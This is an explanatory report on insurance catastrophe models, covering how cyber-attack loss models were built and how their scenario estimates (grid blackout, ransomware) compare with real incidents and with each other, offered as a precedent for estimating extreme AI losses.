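# Cyber catastrophe modeling as a precedent for modeling extreme AI losses

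## What is a catastrophe model, and how did it come to cover cyber attacks?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that insurers use to estimate how often rare, severe events will cause losses of a given size. It combines a list of possible events, the property or firms an insurer covers, and the policy terms. Modelers built the first ones in the 1980s for hurricanes and earthquakes. They have since applied the method to terrorism, liability claims and cyber attacks, according to *Catastrophe Models Property*, a guide from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Cyber attacks were hard to model because people cause the losses and insurers had almost no large past claims to learn from. Extreme losses from artificial intelligence (AI) would raise the same difficulties, so cyber modeling is a possible precedent for estimating them.

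### Why claims history fails for rare disasters

Insurers price most risks from past claims. A company that covers a million cars sees thousands of accidents a year, and its actuaries can use those claims to estimate next year's. This method is unreliable for rare disasters. An event with a 1% chance each year is absent from a 20-year record about 82% of the time, and a company that averaged its claims over such a record would charge nothing to cover it. If the event happens once in those 20 years, the average overstates the risk by implying a 5% annual chance.

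Old claims also go out of date. Population density on the southeast Atlantic coast of the United States rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990, as Churney and Ma (2012) noted for the modeling firm AIR Worldwide, so a repeat of an earlier storm would have cost far more. Few insurers could see this from their own records. They typically managed their business by premium, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017), and sent no exposure data to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Reinsurers worked from statewide totals. Billeter of the broker Aon recalled in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that county-level data "would be crazy granular back then".

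Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on August 24, 1992. AIR was then five years old and had about 30 clients. Within hours it estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. The industry was skeptical because, until Hurricane Hugo in 1989, no disaster had cost insurers more than $1 billion. The final tally was $15.5 billion, although NAIC puts it at $20 billion. Churney and Ma count 11 insurers that failed, while Grossi, Dong and Boissonnade (2008) count nine in *Evolution of Earthquake Risk Modeling*. In both accounts, Andrew exposed the weakness of historical averages. The accounts come from firms that sell models, AIR and its rival Risk Management Solutions (RMS), but regulators make the same point in their guide. AIR's simulated storms already included Florida hurricanes that would cost more than $40 billion.

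The Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles in January 1994 showed that past losses were an unreliable guide to earthquake risk too. Grossi and colleagues calculated that from 1970 through 1994, California insurers paid out $2.07 in earthquake claims for every dollar of premium, but only 26 cents if Northridge is excluded. The earthquake occurred on a fault that nobody had identified, so a model built only from known faults would have missed it as well. Homes accounted for 60% of the insured loss, although insurers had assumed that commercial buildings made up 80% of the risk. Modelers used the huge number of Northridge claims to correct their damage estimates.

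Property insurers were slow to adopt catastrophe models after Hurricane Andrew. Grossi and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 12% used them in March 1994, a year and a half after the hurricane. By 2008, about 90% did. Reinsurers adopted them earlier. Between the two disasters, investors put more than $4 billion into 12 new reinsurers, which relied on modeling from the start.

### The parts of a model

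Karen Clark, who founded AIR, told Claims Journal that the basic structure of catastrophe models had not changed since before Hurricane Andrew. A model starts with an event catalog, which lists thousands of simulated events, each with a size, location, path and annual frequency. Modelers build the catalog from weather records, geology and physics, so it can include storms that have never happened.

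The next part is exposure, which covers the buildings or firms that an event could affect, with their characteristics, values and policy limits. Errors in this data carry through to the result. If an insurer records a wooden house as masonry, the model will underestimate the damage.

A damage function then converts the severity of an event at each location into a loss. For wind, it might give the share of a building's value lost at each wind speed, with different curves for different types of construction. Early damage functions for earthquakes were based largely on expert judgment. In a 1985 study for California, 71 earthquake engineers gave low, best and high estimates of damage for 78 types of structure at seven levels of shaking. Developers used those estimates in their first software and later drew on claims from real earthquakes.

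The policy's terms determine how much of the damage the insurer pays for. A policy with a $1 million deductible and a $5 million limit pays $3 million on damage of $4 million, and $5 million on damage of $20 million. The model repeats this for every policy and event, adds up the payments, and sorts the totals into an exceedance curve, which gives the annual chance that losses reach or exceed each amount.

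An invented example with a catalog of three events shows the arithmetic. The formulas come from *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article in a Casualty Actuarial Society journal.

| Invented event | Annual frequency | Loss | Frequency × loss | Annual chance of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.002 | $40bn | $0.08bn | 0.2% | 500 years |
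| Large | 0.008 | $15bn | $0.12bn | 1.0% | about 100 years |
| Moderate | 0.020 | $5bn | $0.10bn | 3.0% | about 34 years |

The average annual loss is the sum of the fourth column, $0.30 billion. The chance of a loss of $15 billion or more in a given year is one minus the chance that neither the large nor the severe event occurs, or 1 − (0.998 × 0.992) = 0.998%. The return period is the inverse of that chance, about 100 years, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $15 billion. Two such losses can still occur in consecutive years.

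An insurer with these three risks would have no losses in about 55% of 20-year periods, and from that claims history it would estimate an average annual loss of zero. The tail of the curve, which covers the rare and severe losses, depends heavily on frequencies that no one can check against experience. If the modeler doubles the frequency of the $40 billion event from 0.002 to 0.004, the average annual loss rises by about a quarter, to $0.38 billion, but the 1-in-250-year loss jumps from $15 billion to $40 billion.

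The example uses the largest single loss in a year. Modelers also draw a curve for the total of all losses in a year, which is nearly the same when a second event is very unlikely. The total was well above the largest single loss in 2004, when four hurricanes struck Florida and US insured losses reached $22.9 billion, more than Andrew had cost.

Reinsurers use the models to price the cover they sell and to judge how much capital they need to survive a bad year. Catastrophe bonds pay a high yield, but their investors lose principal if a defined disaster occurs. These investors use the models to estimate the chance of that loss and decide whether the yield justifies the risk. In the invented example, a reinsurer that agreed to pay the part of any loss between $10 billion and $20 billion would pay $5 billion on the large event and $10 billion on the severe one, an average of $60 million a year.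 Investors who provided the same cover through a bond would face a 1% annual chance of losing at least half their principal and a 0.2% chance of losing all of it.

### What changes when people cause the peril

Unlike hurricanes, cyber attackers study defenses and look for ways around them. In *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, a report for the insurers' research body the Geneva Association, Pain (2023) argues that cyber losses depend on the incentives and resources of attackers and victims, so even a small shift in the balance between them can change the likelihood and cost of an incident. An annual frequency in a cyber catalog therefore goes out of date whenever either side improves. Defenders can also reduce a loss by patching their software quickly, so the damage function depends partly on their behavior.

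Attackers tend to repeat what has worked. The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a 2026 paper by Moody's, Munich Re, AXIS and Gallagher, gives the example of the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Co-op, Harrods and Marks & Spencer. The multiplication in the invented example is valid only if one event doesn't change the chance of the next, so this repetition undermines it. Insurance can also make a cyber attack more likely, unlike a hurricane, because criminals expect insured companies to be more willing to pay a ransom and may try to steal lists of them.

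Geography is also much less useful for managing cyber risk. In the 19th century, fire insurers stuck pins in a wall map to avoid covering too many buildings in one street. Property insurers still spread their business over different regions to limit accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes claims on many policies. Distance gives little protection against a failure in shared technology. A hospital in Munich and a retailer in Toronto may use the same cloud provider, and an outage at that provider can stop both. The provider is then a single point of failure, a supplier on which many insured firms depend. To measure accumulation risk, an insurer has to record which software and suppliers its customers use, as well as where they are.

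How far a cyber incident spreads depends on its cause. In a classification that Pain takes from Böhme and Kataria, a hardware fault usually stays within part of one firm. An employee who abuses access rights can disable a whole company but seldom affects others, while phishing can catch a few people in each of many firms. Worms and viruses copy themselves between machines and can do severe damage within and across firms at once. Cyber catastrophe models concentrate on this kind of mass malware and on cloud outages, which the Cyber Industry Steering Group considers by far the most probable causes of very large losses to the industry. The group also notes that most natural catastrophe models describe a single peril, whereas a cyber model has to represent everything that a cyber policy might cover.

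### The move into cyber

The Centre for Risk Studies at the University of Cambridge began working with RMS in 2014. The university's own *Developing cyber risk management for Lloyd's of London and the wider (Re)insurance* reports that the centre had "almost no insurance loss data" and no earlier cyber model to build on. It started from scenarios instead, some of them for the Lloyd's of London insurance market. In 2016 the centre and RMS published *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk*, which developed five kinds of attack on information technology as stress tests for insurers. A companion data schema specified how to break down an insurer's policies so that each scenario produced the right payout on each policy. That same year, RMS launched a product based on this work, the Cyber Accumulation Management System.

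A stress test gives the loss if a particular scenario happens, but an exceedance curve needs a catalog of events with a frequency for each, and vendors soon offered such catalogs too. Symantec, a security software company, set up CyberCube in 2015, and the business became independent in 2018. CyberCube launched its probabilistic model, Portfolio Manager, in March 2018, according to Intelligent Insurer's *CyberCube develops cat model for post-pandemic cyber landscape* (2021). AIR followed in October with a model of security breaches and cloud outages. Insurance Journal's *AIR Worldwide Develops Probabilistic Model for Global Cyber Risks* (2018) reported that AIR had calibrated it with data on more than 60,000 incidents and on the security of over 100,000 organizations. Cyence, a start-up founded in 2014, also entered the market, and the insurance software company Guidewire bought it in 2017.

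Sixty thousand incidents are a good basis for estimating ordinary breaches but a much weaker one for estimating an event that hits thousands of policyholders together. Johansmeyer (2024) interviewed five current and former modelers for *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap*, and all of them raised the lack of a relevant past event to refer to. Hurricane Andrew helped property modelers win over customers, and the Northridge earthquake helped them correct their damage functions. Cyber modelers have had to sell their products without comparable events, and results differ widely between vendors. Pain (2023) found that insurers commonly consulted cyber models but had only partly built them into underwriting and capital decisions.

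The market is small. Johansmeyer put the number of vendors at fewer than ten, with CyberCube, Cyence and RMS holding most of the business. One interviewee had worked for a firm that had already left the field. RMS has belonged to Moody's, the credit rating and analytics group, since 2021. AIR is part of Verisk, which supplies data to insurers. Cyence was still operating under Guidewire's name in late 2023, when Pain consulted it.

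CyberCube is still a private company. In October 2025 the investment firm Spectrum Equity agreed to invest more than $180 million, joining ForgePoint Capital, Hudson Structured Capital Management and MTech Capital as investors (CyberCube, 2025). CyberCube (2026) stated that 75% of the 40 largest US and European cyber insurers use its products. Version 6 of its catastrophe model, Portfolio Manager, released in July 2025, includes regional differences in cloud outages and malware attacks (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025, *CyberCube releases latest version of catastrophe model, PMv6*), so cyber modeling still takes some account of location. Most cyber catastrophe bonds have relied on Portfolio Manager, beginning with the one that the insurer Beazley sponsored in 2023, according to the trade news service Artemis.

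## How do a cyber scenario and a cyber model arrive at a loss figure?

Cyber scenarios and probabilistic models calculate the loss from an attack in much the same way, although only the models estimate its frequency. The modeler decides which firms the attack reaches, estimates how much revenue they lose, and applies the terms of their insurance policies. Two scenarios from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies include enough of their assumptions for a reader to follow the calculation.

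### A blackout across 15 states

In *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre, attackers plant malware in the control rooms of power plants in the northeastern United States. In July they use it to wreck 50 generators, about 7% of the region's large ones. The grid becomes unstable, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power.

The economic loss depends mainly on how long the power stays off. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but some places wait weeks, so the modelers averaged the length of the outage across the region. They ran three variants, called S1, S2 and X1.

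| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Average days without power | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Direct cost of the interruption | $60.9bn | $130.2bn | $222.8bn |
| GDP lost over five years | $243bn | $544bn | $1,024bn |
| Insured loss | $21.4bn | $40.0bn | $71.1bn |

The direct cost is about $16 billion per day of outage in every variant. To estimate lost GDP, Lloyd's assumed that the region loses all its exports and half its consumption and labor productivity while the power is off. The region has 29.5% of the US population, so in S1 national consumption over a 91-day quarter falls by 0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78 ÷ 91, or 0.61%. The modelers entered these shocks into a macroeconomic model from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, together with a drop in market confidence of 5% in S1, 10% in S2 and 20% in X1. Those round numbers look like judgment rather than measurement,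 and they matter because the GDP loss they feed into is four to five times the direct cost.

The insured loss comes from a separate calculation, which goes through each group that could make a claim.

| Who claims | Main reasons | S1 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that lose power | Lost business, lawsuits, spoiled stock | $10.5bn | $38.8bn |
| Power companies | Lost sales, damaged generators | $4.5bn | $13.1bn |
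| Firms elsewhere with suppliers in the blackout | Lost business, shareholder lawsuits | $3.7bn | $15.3bn |
| Suppliers of generators, control systems and software | Lawsuits by power companies | $2.3bn | $3.2bn |
| Homeowners and event organizers | Spoiled food, canceled events | $0.5bn | $0.7bn |

Physical damage to the generators accounts for only $0.6 billion in S1. The largest single item, $6.8 billion, comes from an add-on to commercial property insurance that pays when a utility fails. The modelers counted about 40,000 large facilities in the region and assumed that 95% of their property policies include this add-on, with an average payment of $600,000 a day. Payments start only after a waiting period, typically 28 days, and almost all the facilities have backup generators, so the $6.8 billion represents only about 11,000 paid days across all the facilities. A modest change in the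 waiting period or in fuel supplies for the backup generators could change the figure substantially.

Other items depend on many percentages multiplied together. To estimate claims from firms elsewhere that lose a vital supplier, the modelers started with 90,000 large US facilities. They assumed that 95% have the relevant insurance, that a third of those name their main suppliers in the policy, that 80% of those suppliers are in the United States, that the blackout reaches 30% of them, and that fewer than a quarter of those fail to deliver. This leaves at most about 1,700 claims, which the waiting period reduces to about 1,300. Each percentage is reasonable, but an error in any one carries through to the total.

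The modelers also had to guess how courts would read the policies. Much of the loss falls under silent cover, which is cover from policies that neither name cyber attacks nor exclude them. Lloyd's included fires and explosions in the scenario partly because property policies commonly cover them, and it assumed that insurers would have to treat the burned-out generators as fire damage. It also assumed that insurers could refuse claims under policies that exclude malicious cyber attacks. If insurers lost the disputes it assumed they would win, the S1 total would rise by at least $5.5 billion.

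No cyber attack has come close to causing such a blackout. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe for GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, estimates that an attack on the grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyber attack on a grid. A blackout of that size would be close to S2, for which Lloyd's put the direct cost at $130 billion and the GDP loss at $544 billion. The two studies roughly agree on the immediate cost of a blackout, so the much larger GDP figure depends on how the Cambridge modelers estimated the later effects.

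Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle to an attack on this scale. The main difficulty is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Leading states may already be able to do that, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside a war. *Business Blackout* is therefore less plausible as written, because its attackers are a small group of hired programmers who get into more than 100 control rooms. Its insured loss also depends on the assumption that nobody ever identifies the attackers, which prevents insurers from refusing claims on the ground that the attack was an act of war. That assumption would be harder to defend if only a state could carry out the attack. According to GovAI, attacks costing $10 billion look considerably easier.

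### Ransomware on 30 million devices

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) applies the same approach to ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. CyRiM was a research project led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the Cambridge centre did the modeling. The scenario is a worse version of the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017. An employee opens an email attachment about a year-end bonus. The ransomware then spreads through the network and emails itself to everyone in the company's address books.

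Two rates determine how far the malware spreads. The infection rate is the share of firms that it gets into. In S1, the mildest variant, this ranges from 1% for medium-sized mining firms to 9% for the largest education companies. The replication rate is the share of an infected firm's devices that it locks. In the most vulnerable industries, 15% of infected firms lose more than 40% of their devices, compared with 3% in the least vulnerable. The modelers based both rates on records of malware since 1988 and interviews with experts, and adjusted them with a vulnerability score of 1 to 5 for each industry.

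In S1, the ransomware affects one operating system, which runs on 43.1% of the world's devices. It locks nearly 30 million devices in 24 hours and infects 250,000 firms. S2 adds a second operating system, which brings the share of vulnerable devices to 97.3%. In X1, the attackers also send more emails, employees are easier to fool, and the ransomware deletes backups. The number of infected firms exceeds 600,000 only in X1.

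To estimate the loss per firm, CyRiM multiplied the daily revenue at stake by the length of the disruption, up to 30 days. It added $350 to clean each device, or a $700 ransom for each one if the firm chose to pay. A hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees, three devices per employee and annual revenue of $500 million would pay $210,000 to clean its devices if the ransomware locked 20% of them. Losing half its revenue for five days would cost it about $3.4 million. Lost output also makes up most of the direct loss in S1, at $50 billion of the $59 billion.

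The direct loss in S1 averages about $236,000 per infected firm but varies enormously between firms. In the model, companies with more than 2,000 employees have over 1,500 times the daily revenue of small ones, so the result depends heavily on how many large companies the ransomware reaches. The modelers then used data on trade between industries to estimate losses at customers and suppliers.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
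|---|---|---|---|
| Firms infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Direct loss | $59bn | $110bn | $133bn |
| Loss through customers and suppliers | $26bn | $49bn | $60bn |
| Total economic loss | $85bn | $159bn | $193bn |
| Infected firms that claim on insurance | 21,000 | 43,000 | 53,000 |
| Insured loss | $10.2bn | $14.5bn | $27.3bn |
| Part of it from silent cover | $2.4bn | $3.2bn | $5.3bn |

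In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used a different method and reached a figure of similar size. They estimated how much damage WannaCry and NotPetya could have done with modest changes to their code, and put the worst case at around $100 billion.

Insurers pay only 9% to 14% of the economic loss in the Bashe scenario, mainly because few of the infected firms have cover. The modelers estimated that about 9% of those firms would be insured and make a claim. They assumed policy limits of $500,000 to $200 million and deductibles of 5% of the limit. They also had to guess how many lawsuits would follow, and assumed three against technology suppliers in S1, six in S2 and 30 in X1. They called their liability assumptions "highly speculative".

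CyRiM put the claims at 1.2 to 3.4 times annual cyber premiums, which it estimated at $6.4 billion for 2019. Dividing total insured losses by the same premiums gives 1.6 to 4.3. CyRiM's ratios are lower because they exclude silent cover, the claims that traditional property policies would pay, since the premiums for those policies are not part of the $6.4 billion. In S1, subtracting $2.4 billion of silent claims from $10.2 billion of insured losses leaves $7.8 billion, or 1.2 times premiums. The lower ratio is the right one for judging whether cyber premiums are adequate, but an insurer that sells both kinds of policy would have to pay both kinds of claim.

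The insured losses also rise unevenly. From S1 to S2, the number of claimants doubles, but business interruption payments rise by only a third. From S2 to X1, the number of claimants rises by less than a quarter, but those payments rise by two-thirds. Some of the larger increase may come from the deleted backups, which change how policy exclusions apply. Even so, the economic losses look better supported than the insured losses.

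### A simpler model of malware

*Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a model that the insurer Beazley, the broker Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re built together. They wanted anyone to be able to check and run it without special software. The model covers only claims on standalone cyber policies. These policies usually exclude losses from war and from the failure of public utilities, so the scenario in *Business Blackout* would cost their insurers little.

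The model has three scenarios. In the first, attackers hide malware in a widely used software product. In the second, malware spreads by itself from firm to firm. In the third, attackers target a single industry. The model's builders applied each scenario to an artificial portfolio of 20,000 policies, designed to resemble a global market of about 1.2 million policies and $13 billion in premiums.

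An attack must pass through four stages: getting in, gaining higher access rights, moving through the network and doing damage. Each stage has a success rate, which depends on how well the firm defends itself. Suppose an attack gets into 10% of firms and succeeds at the next three stages 60%, 60% and 70% of the time (invented figures). It then does its full damage at about 2.5% of firms (0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70). Another 7.5% of firms stop the attack after it gets in but still pay to investigate and recover. The model counts those costs too, along with losses at firms whose suppliers are victims.

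In the worst case, claims exceed twice the annual premium. On $13 billion of premiums, that would be more than $26 billion, about equal to the total insured loss in Bashe's X1. Relative to premiums, however, Bashe is more severe. In the 2024 model, premiums in the artificial portfolio average 1.05% of policy limits, the most that insurers have agreed to pay, so claims of twice the premium would use only about 2% of those limits.

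The estimates of recovery costs are better grounded than those in the Cambridge scenarios, because they come largely from Beazley's own claims. But those claims arose from attacks on individual firms, and costs could be higher if thousands of firms needed the same specialists at once. The size of the attack is a judgment. Georgiou describes the inputs as deliberately extreme, close to the upper bound of what the builders thought technically possible, and warns that the results are highly sensitive to them.

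### Adding a frequency

None of these estimates includes an annual frequency that an insurer could use to set a price. Lloyd's judged its blackout to be within the 1-in-200-year return period that insurers must be able to survive, but it applied that one threshold to three variants whose insured losses differ more than threefold. CyRiM placed X1 at the 95th percentile, which measures its severity relative to other versions of the same attack, not how often such an attack would occur. Georgiou states that current data cannot support an objective probability for the 2024 scenarios.

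Even without a frequency, an insurer can apply a scenario to its own policies to see whether it could pay the claims. To set a price, the insurer also needs to know how often to expect the loss. If the S1 blackout had a 0.5% chance each year, it would add $107 million to the industry's average annual loss, compared with $21 million at 0.1%.

Even a reliable frequency for one scenario would not give the 1-in-200-year loss. Suppose ten unrelated attacks could each cost insurers $20 billion, and each has a 0.5% annual chance. The chance that at least one happens in a given year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, so a loss of at least $20 billion has a return period of about 20 years. An insurer that had studied only one of the ten would estimate 200 years. A probabilistic model therefore needs a catalog that covers all the main ways a large loss could occur.

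CyberCube describes each event in its catalog with four components: a threat actor, the techniques it uses, the single point of failure it attacks, and the impact. The actor and techniques help determine how often an attack succeeds. The single point of failure identifies the insured firms at risk, and the impact determines what they lose. Suppose ten criminal groups can attack a large cloud provider. Each has a 5% chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a 4% chance of success. The annual frequency of successful attacks is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.02. The modeler could then divide this frequency among catalog entries for outages of different lengths.

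| Invented outage | Share of successful attacks | Annual frequency | Insured loss | Frequency × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 70% | 0.014 | $1bn | $14m |
| Three days | 25% | 0.005 | $5bn | $25m |
| Ten days | 5% | 0.001 | $20bn | $20m |

One scenario has now produced three events, with a combined average annual loss of $59 million. A modeler can create many more by varying the provider, the length of the outage and the number of customers who have a backup. A 2019 study by CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter was based on 23 scenarios, and varying each of that many scenarios can produce a large catalog of events.

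Errors in these inputs multiply. If the number of groups, their willingness to attack and their success rate are each twice what the modeler assumed, the true frequency is eight times the estimate. Past incidents are a poor guide to attacks this large, so modelers ask experts.

Halstead and Righetti did this publicly for computer worms that destroy data. They broke the risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage, and surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in each round. The typical expert and the typical forecaster agreed on the overall risk to within a factor of about ten, but they disagreed sharply about some of the inputs, especially how willing states are to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. Because errors in the inputs can cancel out, agreement on the total is weak evidence that the inputs are right.

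The 2024 model is deliberately not probabilistic. Making it probabilistic would have meant replacing each fixed input, such as the length of an outage, with a range of values and a probability for each. Georgiou notes that this would make the model more complex and that the probabilities would be hard to validate, because firms depend on technology in complicated ways.

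## How well do the figures agree with real events and with each other?

Since 2017, several cyber incidents have hit many firms at once, and insurers can compare the costs with the models' estimates. The most expensive of these incidents cost insurers about $3 billion. In 2023, estimates of the industry's 1-in-200-year loss from three leading models ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The $3 billion loss is consistent with these estimates, because a 1-in-200-year loss would probably not occur within a decade. The incidents are more useful for checking how losses spread and which policies pay for them.

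### What the largest incidents cost

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) compares the published estimates of the economic losses below. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites the insured loss figures.

| Incident | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | $4bn (Cyence) | $60m |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | $10bn (White House) | $3bn |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | $1.7bn (Cyence) or $5.4bn (Parametrix) | $0.4bn to $1.5bn (CyberCube) |

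WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. An insurer with policies in dozens of countries could still have received claims arising from the same flaw. Insurers paid 1.5% of the economic loss, compared with 9% to 14% in the Bashe scenario, probably because few victims had cyber cover. The outbreak ended early, after a security researcher registered a web address that stopped the ransomware from spreading.

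The NotPetya malware, which destroyed data, entered through an update to Ukrainian tax software and reached at least 65 countries, partly through multinationals with offices in Ukraine. An insurer that had recorded only its customers' cloud providers would have missed the tax software as a single point of failure. The White House's estimate of $10 billion has become the standard figure for the economic loss, but the research organization RAND estimated between $3 billion and $57 billion.

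Property Claim Services, a Verisk business that compiles industry losses, attributed about 90% of the insured loss from NotPetya to silent cover, under policies that insurers had not priced for cyber attacks. The drugmaker Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, equal to nearly half of the industry's insured loss. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike action and Western governments had blamed Russia's military for the attack. A New Jersey court sided with Merck, reasoning that insurers had never changed the exclusion's old wording to include cyber attacks. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024.

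Lloyd's responded to both problems. From 2020 it required property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses. From March 31, 2023, it also required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function, and to set out how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible. A repeat of NotPetya would therefore lead to claims under different policies, and whether some of them were paid might depend on who launched the attack. In InsuranceERM's *Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, CyberCube expects new exclusions of this kind to make insurers' capital requirements differ significantly. An insurer can't use the $3 billion to estimate what the same malware would cost it today.

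On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. The crashes stopped work at many firms that had bought the software to reduce their cyber risk.

Estimates of the economic loss differ threefold. Parametrix, which specializes in cloud outages, put it at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. Johansmeyer preferred Cyence's $1.7 billion, largely because the higher figure conflicted with the insurance industry's estimates of the insured loss. The economic and insured figures are therefore not independent checks on each other. If the highest estimate of the insured loss were right, insurers would have paid 88% of Cyence's economic loss. That share seems too high, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

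CyberCube published its range within a week of the failure. Later claims data don't separate out losses from CrowdStrike, but they show no sign of a major shock. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) puts the US loss ratio, or claims as a percentage of premiums, at 48.7% in 2024. US prices fell for eight consecutive quarters through early 2026, starting just before the failure. This evidence fits the lower half of CyberCube's range better than it fits $1.5 billion, but it can't determine the loss.

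### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service failed in more than 70 countries. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, reported that the cause was a technical fault and that more than 80% of the service's gateway servers stopped responding at the worst point. CyberCube counted 38 hours of disruption, 18 of them severe. Policies that cover a supplier's failure commonly start paying after eight to 12 hours, so the outage looked like the kind of event insurers fear.

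The estimates of the insured loss were nevertheless low. CyberCube expected less than $100 million, with an upper limit of $350 million. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports estimates of $300 million to $500 million from the rating agency Morningstar DBRS and $700 million from the broker Acrisure. Marsh Re, the reinsurance broker formerly called Guy Carpenter, expected a minimal effect on the market.

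CyberCube gave its reasons for the low estimate in Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*. Many policies cover a supplier's failure only if an attack caused it. Customers could switch to other ways of communicating, and most businesses can complete a sale without email. A damage function that multiplied the number of customers by their revenue and the hours lost would greatly overestimate the losses from such an event. To avoid that error, a modeler has to know which suppliers a firm uses and what it can still do without each one.

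CyberCube's and Acrisure's figures differ sevenfold even though both came after the outage, when its cause, length and reach were largely known and neither firm had to estimate how often such an event would happen. The difference came entirely from how they judged the effect on customers and the wording of their policies.

### What 24 events can tell a modeler

Johansmeyer has compiled the longest list of past cyber catastrophes. An early version had 16 events since 1999, with economic losses of about $260 billion, adjusted for inflation. A later count in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, had 21 events and $310.4 billion in losses, and The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* raised the total to $326.4 billion. The 2026 list has 24 events from 1998 through 2024, with losses totaling about $356 billion in 2025 dollars.

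New disasters explain little of the increase. The four events of 2023 and 2024 cost $5.3 billion together, and most of the rest of the increase came from older events that Johansmeyer added or revalued. An event qualifies only if it cost at least $800 million and had a significant number of victims. Johansmeyer (2026) explains in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* that this rule excludes the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost £1.9 billion, more than Johansmeyer's figure for CrowdStrike, with much of the loss falling on the carmaker's suppliers and dealers. For an insurer that covered those firms, the attack could still have been an accumulation event.

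Events through 2004 account for 82% of the total losses, and the seven events since 2009 for only about $24 billion. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, together account for $146 billion. Johansmeyer reads the decline in losses as a sign that security has matured, and treats 2017 as the likely extreme for the future.

The early figures are weak evidence for that view. One security firm, Mi2g, is the only source for eight of the events, and its estimates also determined the figures for SoBig and MyDoom. Other experts accused Mi2g of exaggerating cyber risks. If its estimates were too high, both the past losses and the decline were smaller than the list suggests. Recent figures can be just as uncertain. Published estimates for the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, ranged from $1 billion to $15.8 billion, and Johansmeyer chose the lowest after consulting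 an insurance expert.

Even perfect loss figures couldn't confirm a 1-in-200-year estimate. The 27 years from 1998 through 2024 could easily have passed without an event that extreme, even if its annual chance never changed.

| True return period | Chance of no such event in 27 years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% |
| 50 years | 58% |
| 200 years | 87% |
| 1,000 years | 97% |

A record of 27 years without such an event is good evidence against a return period of 10 years. It barely distinguishes 200 years from 1,000, and it raises the odds of 200 years relative to 50 by a factor of only one and a half. Equally strong evidence against a return period of 200 years would require about 600 years without an event.

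The calculation is also generous because it assumes the risk stayed the same. Few firms had cyber insurance in 2003, and most of today's large cloud services didn't exist. A modeler could estimate what SoBig would cost under current policies, but the estimate would depend on the same assumptions the modeler wanted to test. Losses with return periods of five or ten years would provide a fairer test, because large errors in a model's estimates of them would soon become apparent.

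Writing in InsuranceERM, CyberCube agrees that few incidents have become major insured losses, but argues from near misses that much larger ones are plausible. WannaCry fits this argument because its spread depended on how quickly someone found its kill switch. CyberCube benefits from concern about large losses, but a list of past events does leave out how close some of them came to being worse.

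### Three models and one portfolio

In 2023 Guy Carpenter ran the models from CyberCube, Cyence and Moody's RMS on the same portfolio. Its report *Through the Looking Glass* gave these ranges.

| Return period | Lowest model | Highest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $5.5bn | $24.4bn | 4.4 |
| 200 years | $15.6bn | $33.4bn | 2.1 |

The models differed by about $18 billion at both points, so the relative gap was smaller for the rarer loss. They differed more on frequency than the second row suggests. In one model, a loss of $24.4 billion or more would occur once in 50 years. In another, the 1-in-200-year loss was only $15.6 billion, so a loss of $24.4 billion or more would occur less than once in 200 years. The estimated frequency of the same loss therefore differed by a factor of more than four. A reinsurer pricing cover for losses of that size could charge four times as much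 with one model as with the other.

Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens*, a companion study published in June 2023, examined why the three models' results differ. It ran each firm in a sample through the models to estimate the firm's average annual loss. It then calculated each firm's coefficient of variation, the spread of the three estimates divided by their average, and used machine learning to find which inputs best explained the variation.

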